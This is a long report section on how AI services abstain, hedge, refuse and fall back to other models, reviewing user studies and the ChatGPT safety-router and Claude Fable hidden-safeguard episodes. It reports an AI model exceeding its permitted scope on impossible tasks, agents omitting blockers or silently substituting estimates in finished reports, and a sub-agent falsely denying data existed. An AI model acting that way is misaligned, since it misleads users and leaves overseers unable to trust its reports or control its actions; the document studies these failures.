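A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" is the least useful way to decline, because it leaves the user unsure whether to rephrase, wait or look elsewhere. A better reply to the dissertation question would be that the service has no reliable record of the title and that the university library's catalogue should list it. The system must also claim only what it has established. It can say "I found no reliable answer", but "no such dissertation exists" is a new claim that may be false, like the models' denials of Minecraft items in DeclineCraft.

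### When the doubtful step is an action

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reads its answer. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the whole sequence is right only 67 percent of the time.

Asking for confirmation at every step would defeat the purpose of the agent, so the threshold should depend on whether a step can be undone. Suppose a right step is worth $1 and stopping costs $0.10. If a bad email draft costs $0.50 to fix, Chow's rule lets the agent write the draft at a confidence of 0.27. If sending the wrong email does $50 of damage, the agent needs a confidence of 0.98 to send it. The agent can therefore look up a share price, prepare the order and check the quantity while still somewhat unsure, then stop before placing the order. Where possible, the designer should replace irreversible steps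 with reversible ones, for example by archiving files before deleting them.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions.

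Another danger with impossible tasks is that a blocked agent may look for a way around the block. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's result is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, through permissions it can't change. A low confidence score wouldn't have stopped Sol, because the harm came from what it did after failing.

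### An abstention that carries a reason

Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents. If a sub-agent returns nothing, the main agent has no basis for deciding whether to ask the user, try another sub-agent or give up. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained sub-agents to return a reason with each abstention. They worked on an assistant for merchants at Shopify, an e-commerce company. Its coordinator, which runs Claude Sonnet 4.6, passes requests to smaller models, including one that builds customer lists and another that answers questions about sales.

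| Reason returned | Customers the merchant wanted to find | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Those who might buy shoes wholesale | Asks what would indicate such interest |
| Insufficient input | Buyers of French horns, trombones or trumpets | Asks which products the merchant means |
| Missing capability | Men between 30 and 50 | Explains that it can't filter by age or gender, and suggests other criteria |
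| Misrouting | Repeat visitors who never bought anything | Sends the request to the sub-agent that can tag them first |

Before this training, the sub-agent tried to carry out all four requests. It looked for men between 30 and 50 by searching for customer tags with those words. The assistant then falsely told the merchant that there were no such customers, instead of saying that the filter didn't exist.

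To produce the training data, the researchers used 1,202 requests labelled by people to refine the instructions for four language models that acted as judges. The judges then sorted real requests, and a request became an example of abstention only if all four chose the same reason. The final training set had 13,853 examples, including 1,086 abstentions.

On 4,000 test requests, the share of correct responses rose from 68.5 to 78.9 percent. When the four reasons were described in the prompt, without training, the share was only 70.5 percent. GPT-5 graded these responses and was also one of the four judges behind the training labels, so a separate check by human experts is stronger evidence. On 2,000 real requests from June 2026, the experts rated 84 percent of the new system's replies as successful, and 71.5 percent of the existing system's.

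When the sub-agents declined a request, the experts agreed 93 percent of the time, but the sub-agents declined only 70 percent of the requests they should have. Together with their overall accuracy of 93 percent, these figures imply that the sub-agents should have declined about 400 of the 2,000 requests. They carried out roughly 120 of those and wrongly declined about 20 others.

Training also cost much less than having a separate model check every request. Xie and colleagues put the one-off cost of training at $3,293, compared with about $90,000 a month for a single judge model to screen 10 million requests.

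Nearly all of the improvement came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, which should have abstained on almost a quarter of its requests. The sales sub-agent should have abstained on less than 2 percent, and the share of its valid queries that correctly answered the request stayed at 75 percent. None of the four reasons for abstaining covers a request that is clear, complete and within the sub-agent's scope but still too hard for it. To catch such requests, a designer would have to add a fifth reason, based on one of the confidence signals described earlier, and the coordinator could then call a stronger model.

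### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

The coordinator or the user can act on a failure only if the agent mentions it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

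In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more pessimistic about the similar scores. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading while the challenge grows, so steady scores would mean that safety is losing ground.

An agent can also fall back silently, by working around an obstacle without mentioning it. If it can't find the sales file, for example, it may estimate the figures from an older one and deliver a finished report. The user then has no reason to doubt the report, and a model cascade that scores only the final text may accept it.

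OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Developers who use the same models in their own products would need to add similar instructions and test them, since the earlier results on abstention also changed with the prompt. One useful instruction would be to list every step the agent couldn't complete and what it did instead. The service can check that list against its own log of missing files and failed tool calls, which doesn't depend on the agent's account. It can then hold back any report that omits a problem recorded in the log.

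## How people respond when a system admits uncertainty or declines

The calculations so far assume that a warning prevents some errors and that a refusal costs the user about $0.10. Both assumptions depend on how people respond to the message, which several experiments since 2021 have measured. Their results seem to conflict unless one separates four outcomes.

Suppose a student asks for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and the service says it isn't sure but offers a title. *Satisfaction* is how much the student likes the reply. *Trust* is the belief that the service is dependable. *Reliance* is acting on the reply, such as copying the title into a bibliography without looking it up. A *correct decision* means the bibliography ends up with the right title. The student may find the reply annoying but still be better off for it, or may trust the service less but copy the title anyway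 because checking is a nuisance.

Only the last outcome shows whether the message helped. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to know the right answers, so researchers may be tempted to measure one of the other three instead.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

The simplest warning is a hedge at the start of the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people in the US. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and all of them could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one group, half of the replies began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase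 such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without warnings | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

Only the first-person warning differed significantly from no warning. It raised accuracy by 8.9 points and made people less keen to use the system, although their belief in its competence and honesty hardly changed.

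The researchers placed the warnings at random, so the warnings gave no information about which answers were wrong. People probably benefited by checking more. Those in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34 percent of answers with a warning and 23 percent of those without. They were about as accurate on answers without a warning (74 percent) as on those with one (76 percent), so the warnings may have made them more careful throughout. Warnings that appeared mainly on wrong answers might work even better.

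However, the warning only made up for a bad assistant. People without any AI did slightly better than those who got the warning, and took less time. The warning could help less with an AI that is wrong less than half the time.

These results also allow a rough estimate of a warning's value. The error rate fell by about a quarter, from 36.1 to 27.2 percent. If a warning prevents a quarter of the errors that would otherwise cost $2 each, a wrong answer shown with a warning costs $1.50 on average. At the earlier prices, an answer from the most expensive model is then worth showing if it has at least a 0.60 chance of being right, instead of 0.67. A warning therefore makes a few more answers worth showing, but not one with a 0.08 chance of being right.

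### What readers can and can't tell from the wording

Small changes in the phrase that introduces an answer can have a large effect on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this effect.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

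People relied on "fairly sure" answers more often than "pretty sure" ones, though a designer might treat the two phrases as the same. They relied on "I'm not sure" answers 4 percent of the time, far below the roughly 73 percent agreement with first-person hedged answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One reason for the difference is that agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, since it includes people who looked up an answer and found it was right.

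Without phrases that express uncertainty, readers are poor judges of whether a model's answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o were right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

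In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident when the explanation expressed more confidence. They were also more confident when it was longer, even though longer explanations didn't make them better at spotting errors.

The researchers then simulated a service that matches its wording to the model's confidence, by keeping only the cases where the two already matched. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it.

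In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could search the web, and they gave more correct answers when they saw first-person warnings. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants had only the model's reply and their own knowledge, and they didn't improve. The studies differ in other ways too, but their results suggest that a warning helps mainly when the user can consult another source.

### Scores, diagrams and coloured words

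A service can also display its confidence as a number or a picture. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three such displays, with 192 people in four groups. The participants had experience with language models but did not work in medicine, and nearly all had a degree. As in the 2024 experiment, they answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI that was right on half of them.

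One group saw a confidence score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into reasoning steps, each with its own score. A third saw each word on a red background, which was darker for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
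| One score | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Diagram of steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Coloured words | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The coloured words raised agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones. Some participants used them to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise". The diagram reduced outside checking without raising agreement, perhaps because people treated reading it as checking. The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers but had no clear effect on what they did.

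Villavicencio and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2024 experiment, so the lack of improvement is a reason for caution about the earlier result, but it doesn't refute it. An 80 percent chance of detecting a gain as large as the one Kim and colleagues found requires about 420 independent answers per group. Each group here gave 384, and answers from the same person aren't independent. The displays also differed from a spoken-style hedge, and the scores behind them were often too high. Many participants checked the AI's answers without being told to because they had seen AI errors before, which left less for a display to improve.

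### Refusals and how often people will accept them

A refusal can't mislead anyone about the answer, but people dislike it more than a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the US each rate replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance.

One group saw nine true and nine false answers. The other groups saw two or four refusals, and the remaining answers were half true and half false. Some refusals consisted only of "I'm unable to answer that question." Others included a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

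People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale.

The next table shows satisfaction with the refusals themselves, from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
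| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the improvement was not statistically significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons people saw.

People preferred guesses to refusals when they rated single replies, but when they rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, the systems that refused did about as well as the one that never refused. A provider who looked only at the ratings of single replies would conclude that the service should guess. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such preferences could teach it to guess, much as benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing.

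People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception and rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a service that guessed to please them would mislead people who are less able to notice.

People judged the answers they did get equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused. In this experiment they were right to, since half of the answers were false in every group. A real service that declined its least reliable answers would be more accurate on the rest, and regular users might notice over time, but the experiment couldn't test this because it was a single session of 18 ready-made replies.

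The number of refusals may therefore matter more than their wording. The refusal rates in the experiment were 11 and 22 percent. Switchcraft, the router for AI agents, declined only 9 percent of requests in its main test, but other services would have to decline far more. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones so imperfectly that cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent means discarding over half of the valid answers. Such a service would decline more than half of all questions. A polite explanation is unlikely to make that acceptable, so the operator would do better to improve the models, add a search step, or give some of the doubtful answers with a warning.

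### General warnings about AI

Services such as ChatGPT and Gemini also display a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this kind of notice with much more thorough warnings in a study of 500 US adults who used AI fairly often. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual notice, below five sample conversations about health. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and showing an example of a bad reply.

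Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who read cards about the risks. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear effect.

People's confidence in deciding when to rely on AI averaged 3.97 in the baseline group and 3.85 with the cards, which isn't a significant difference. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The cards contained warnings but little advice on how to act on them.

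The cards' effect depended on what people already knew. In the baseline group, participants with the least understanding of language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed participants, and the better-informed participants became more confident in their decisions. Confidence fell among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

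After reading the cards, people shifted towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but they still preferred AI for companionship.

Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, so it's unclear whether the lower trust corrected excessive trust or whether good decisions justified the greater confidence. The baseline group also saw the standard line, so the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect.

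### What to tell a person who takes over

When a system hands a question to a staff member, the designer has to decide what that person will see. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used real conservation data to test the effects of showing people the AI's prediction and of telling them that the AI had deferred. These choices significantly changed the accuracy of people's judgments.

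This undermines a common way of evaluating deferral, in which researchers collect the AI's answers and people's answers separately and then calculate how well the two would have done together. The calculation assumes that people judge a case the same way whether or not an AI has just passed it to them. CoDoC's results on past mammograms depend on the same assumption.

A later study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found that withholding unreliable predictions partly protected treatment accuracy from inaccurate AI. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they made significantly more false-negative errors, missing something that was present.

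They may have assumed that the AI gave no answer because there was nothing to find. A hospital could try adding a sentence such as "This does not mean that the result is normal", but it would have to test whether that helps. It should also count missed cases and false alarms separately, since overall accuracy can improve even when one of them increases.

### Whether warnings are worth the trouble

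Critics of warnings can say that people ignore them, find them annoying or misread them. There is some evidence for each complaint.

The best evidence on whether users ignore hedging comes from real conversations, and it suggests that ordinary hedging has only a small effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges with AI assistants and used a language model to label what users did next. Relative to accepting the answer, users were only about 10 percent more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after an answer with uncertain wording than after other answers. This correlation may not reflect the effect of the wording itself, because difficult questions may produce both uncertain answers and doubtful users. The records also miss anyone who left the chat to check elsewhere.

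The evidence on whether hedges and refusals annoy users is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to use a fictional search engine when it hedged in the first person, but half the answers shown to that group contained a hedge. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated refusals very poorly, but the refusals did not lower the average rating of the whole system. In Biswas and Lin's data, users seeking information were more likely to dispute a refusal than to ask for its basis.

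Misreading is the most serious of the three, because it can make a warning harmful. The diagram of reasoning steps discouraged outside checks, and the coloured words increased agreement with wrong answers. Measuring satisfaction wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem. In Zheng and colleagues' clarifying-question experiment, participants were happier but accepted more flawed recommendations.

A system that doesn't admit uncertainty can also lose users' trust when its answers turn out to be false. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from AI. Of those who used language models, 31 percent said that such errors had greatly reduced their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss and 49 percent none. Some apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example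 of a false answer. One of them had relied on ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it. The survey recruited participants through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

The case for a warning is strongest when it concerns a particular answer and the user can check that answer elsewhere. The case for a general statement about AI is much weaker, and detailed displays need testing before anyone relies on them. The annoyance seems tolerable if warnings and refusals are uncommon. None of these experiments tested telling users that a different model had answered, and the evidence on that comes from the products discussed in the next section.

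### Advice on wording, placement and frequency

The table separates advice that an experiment has tested from advice that only seems to follow from the results.

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Begin a doubtful answer with "I'm not sure, but" | Tested by experiment: accuracy rose, willingness to use the system fell (Kim and colleagues) |
| Match the phrase to the confidence, using a few fixed phrases | Partly tested, in a simulation (Steyvers and colleagues) |
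| Keep doubtful answers short | Partly tested: length raised readers' confidence without helping them spot errors (Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Give a reason for a refusal | Tested: satisfaction rose when refusals were rare (Nahar and colleagues) |
| Say which part is doubtful and where to check it | Inference: people who read general warnings rarely knew what to verify |
| Put the doubt before the answer, with a link to an outside source beside it | Inference: the hedge that worked came first, but no experiment here compared positions |
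| Avoid coloured words and step diagrams unless a test supports them | Tested: no gain in accuracy, and some harmful changes in behaviour (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
| Warn only about answers in a doubtful range | Inference: no experiment here compared warnings on some answers with warnings on all |
| Keep refusals to about one in ten replies if possible | Partly tested: reasons helped at 11 percent but not clearly at 22 percent |

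Replies to the question about a supplier's return policy might look like this. The confidence levels are only examples, and each service should calculate its own from its prices.

| Confidence | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | "You can return unopened goods within 30 days." |
| 0.65 | "I'm not sure, but I think you can return unopened goods within 30 days. The supplier's returns page has the current rule." |
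| 0.30 | "I can't give you a reliable deadline because I found two that conflict. The supplier's returns page has the current rule." |

The reason given in the last reply has to be true. Nahar and colleagues assigned reasons to refusals for their experiment, but a real service should mention conflicting documents only if its search found some.

Before release, the operator can test the messages on questions whose answers it knows. Half of the users see an answer with the message, half see the same answer without it, and everyone can use their usual sources. The test should include both right and wrong answers, and the operator should record how often users accept and reject each kind, because a warning that makes people reject wrong answers may also make them reject right ones.

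## How ChatGPT and Claude have told users that a different model answered

ChatGPT and Claude have both given users answers from a different model than they expected, sometimes without telling them. Most of these switches happened because a safety check flagged a message or a user reached a usage limit, not because the first model was likely to be wrong. They are still useful evidence on silent and visible fallback because the products are widely used and people reacted strongly. The evidence comes from company documents, complaints and press reports, which show what people objected to but not whether a notice helped anyone make a better decision.

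### ChatGPT's router and its usage limits

ChatGPT began choosing between GPT-5 models automatically in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including measured correctness and when users switched models themselves.

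In a second kind of switch, a mini version of each model took over once users reached their usage limit, whatever they asked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, gives the limit for two of the paid plans as 160 messages every three hours, after which the mini version answers until the limit resets. A hard question could therefore go to a weaker model just because the user had already sent 160 messages.

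Within the same month, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. Only paying users could go back to older models.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for users on the free and low-cost Go plans. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. OpenAI recorded it in its release notes. A notice that appears only when the model switches would not have revealed the change, because the automatic switching had stopped.

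### The safety router of September 2025

On 27 September 2025, users discovered that ChatGPT was also redirecting some messages for safety reasons. Lex (2025), a pseudonymous user, tested this the next day and reported in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that prompts meant for GPT-5's automatic mode went to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

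Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that day in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced (Willison, 2025). Turley said that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The system chose whether to switch separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

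OpenAI had safety reasons for the router. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) says the company had been sending the sensitive parts of conversations, such as signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, and would now send many of them to GPT-5 Instant to respond faster. Mental health experts advised on the changes, which were meant to calm conversations and direct people to crisis services. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* also mentions US lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT assisted in a teenager's suicide.

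None of this explains why OpenAI didn't show a notice. It may have worried that a person in distress might take "we have moved you to another model" as a rejection, but Turley didn't give that reason in his statement.

Disclosure on request is weak because users have to suspect a switch before they ask. The router also decides message by message, so they would have to ask after every reply. According to The Decoder, Lex's test found that prompts about the model's own persona also triggered a switch, so the model that answers "Which model are you?" may not be the one that wrote the previous reply.

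Some ChatGPT users saw a label showing which model had answered. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user described a reply with a GPT-5 label under it, while the menu at the top still showed GPT-4o. The label was probably accurate, but the user thought the mismatch was either an undisclosed substitution or a mistake.

Paying users were especially angry. One quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield noted that users couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when a switch happened. The Decoder reported that harmless personal messages often triggered a switch too, and that some users found this patronising. Telling users about each switch would have addressed the secrecy, but not the complaint that adults should be able to choose their own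 model.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI has since been more open about its practice for cybersecurity and biology. In early 2026, it rerouted some users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, after security checks. According to a post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company planned to add notifications to every version of Codex, so the rerouting came before the notices.

OpenAI describes a different sequence for GPT-5.6 on its help page. If a request needs an additional check, the user sees a message that the response may take longer. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but may do worse on complex requests. If the response fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", and that ChatGPT won't either when it gets the same feature.

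That promise covers only one control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that when users reach a limit on the Thinking setting, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". Users can learn from a help page that this might happen, but not whether another model wrote the answer they are reading.

Anthropic handles the limit on its Fable models differently. Users who reach it can pay for more use with credits or switch to another model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 promotional access*. Users who switch therefore know about the change before they read the next answer.

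### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but it has extra safeguards. Classifiers check each request, and if they flag it as risky in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that users of the website and apps get a notice naming the model that handled the request.

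Fable's original system card treated requests aimed at frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems used to train large models, differently from other categories. Fable would keep answering them, but less effectively, and this would "not be visible to the user". The possible methods were changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or using a lightly retrained version. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

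Strictly speaking, this wasn't a fallback, because no other model took over. A label naming the model would still have read "Claude Fable 5".

Anthropic imposed the restriction because Fable could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. In the original passage, reprinted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company admitted it was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development were. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

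Those figures are small, but the effect on the organisations concerned would have been large. If they accounted for all the affected requests and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to at least 30 percent of their requests (0.03/0.1). The share would be lower if they used Claude more than average.

The company had disclosed the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page document, where most users would not find it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the launch announcement left this safeguard out. The developer guide from the same day, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), also left it out, listing only three areas in which the checks block requests.

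Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) summarised the main complaint in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*: people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage".

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. It told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. By 11 June, the system card described the revised policy, and its changelog recorded the change.

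The company kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. It warned that users might see more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifiers flag by mistake.

### The arguments for and against hiding it

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard so that it could release Fable quickly with very few false positives. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making one robust enough takes time, and that a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly.

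This is a real advantage, but a false positive does more harm if the user doesn't know about it. Someone who gets a notice can discount the answer or go elsewhere. Someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it. Suppose a harmless request that falls back visibly costs the user $0.10, the earlier price of abstaining, while an unnoticed bad answer costs $2. The visible safeguard then does less harm to legitimate users unless it causes more than 20 times as many false positives. (The comparison leaves out how well each version stops the people it is aimed at.)

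Critics also argued that hidden weakening would spoil evaluations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports their fear that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or use it for research in the public interest. For example, a researcher might give Fable 200 tasks on training infrastructure, of which it would normally solve 80 percent. If a hidden safeguard halved its success rate on 60 of them, its score would fall to 68 percent, and the researcher would report this as Fable's ability. With visible fallback, the researcher could report 80 percent for the 140 tasks that Fable answered and score the other 60 separately.

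Anthropic's own results show why it matters to record which model answered. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. According to the system card, some of Fable's scores are slightly lower because they include answers from Opus 4.8. Outside evaluators can now make the same distinction, since UK AISI's *Fallbacks* reports that the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute records which model produced each answer.

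The other objection concerned trust. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". Most users were very unlikely to be affected by the safeguard, but they couldn't confirm that from the answers, so they could still suspect it when Fable failed. If 10 percent of Fable's normal answers and all of its weakened ones were bad, the chance that an average user's bad answer was a weakened one would be 0.3 percent. For an organisation with 30 percent of its requests affected, the chance would be 81 percent. People in AI research therefore had good reason to suspect the safeguard whenever Fable failed.

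The episode is imperfect evidence on silent fallback because people were angry about the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. The LessWrong essay treats the decision to withhold capabilities from AI research as a separate cause, which probably would have caused an uproar on its own. Willison welcomed the visible version but would have preferred no restriction at all. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models but made a serious mistake in hiding the restriction. Critics who disagreed about the restriction still agreed that Anthropic should have told users when it applied.

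Anthropic's argument for secrecy doesn't apply to telling users that an answer is doubtful. A safety classifier has to stop people who are trying to get past it, but users have no such barrier to get past when they learn that confidence is low. At most, some might reword easy questions to get a more expensive model, and a provider can prevent that with a spending limit.

### How Claude shows a switch today

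Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the current design, which is much the same for the Fable models. When a safeguard flags a request, Claude normally reruns it on a less capable model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model switched, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back, which avoids the mismatch in the ChatGPT complaint.

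Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Some requests get no fallback. For example, Opus 5 blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning.

The fallback model depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* names Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can cause a switch. The label shows users that the model changed, but they may not know why.

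Anthropic bills the fallback answer separately, at the rates of the model that produced it. A request blocked before any output is free in some categories and billed in others, including biology and frontier model development. Anthropic charges for blocked requests to deter organised attacks on its safeguards, and chose to bill the categories with the fewest false positives. At launch, Anthropic had promised in its developer guide not to bill the input of any request blocked before output.

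Fallback is off by default for developers who use Claude through the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request then returns a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber". Developers who turn fallback on can let Anthropic choose the model or name up to three, which the system tries in order. If all of them decline, the response is a refusal. An overloaded server or a rate limit on the requested model doesn't trigger a fallback.

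The response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker at the point where one model took over from another, and a list of every attempt with its token counts. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to base their statistics on this list, because records kept under the requested model's name will be wrong after every fallback.

A developer can still hide this fallback from users by accident. After one fallback, the API may send later messages in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies carry no switch marker, because no model declined them. An application that shows a notice only when it finds the marker would therefore notify the user only once, even though the weaker model was still answering. The list of attempts and the model name do show that the fallback model answered.

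Even a perfect record of model switches goes only to the developer. A company that builds a customer service assistant on Claude can log every switch without telling its customers.

### Which features suit a low-confidence switch

Most of Claude's design would also work for a cascade or router that switches models because an answer is doubtful, but some parts would need to change.

| Feature | Claude's safety fallback | A low-confidence fallback |
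|---|---|---|
| Notice | The model switched | The model switched, and whether the new answer is also doubtful |
| Label | Name of the model that answered | The same, next to the confidence in this answer |
| Reason for developers | Policy category, such as "cyber" | Cause of the doubt, such as missing information or difficulty |
| Later messages | Stay on the fallback model | Return to the usual choice of model |
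| Pause setting | Available, off by default | Worth offering, especially before a slow or expensive attempt |
| Billing | Each attempt recorded separately | The same, with a policy on who pays for rejected answers |
| API default | Refusal until the developer opts in | Abstention until the developer opts in |
| No suitable model left | Refusal | Abstention |

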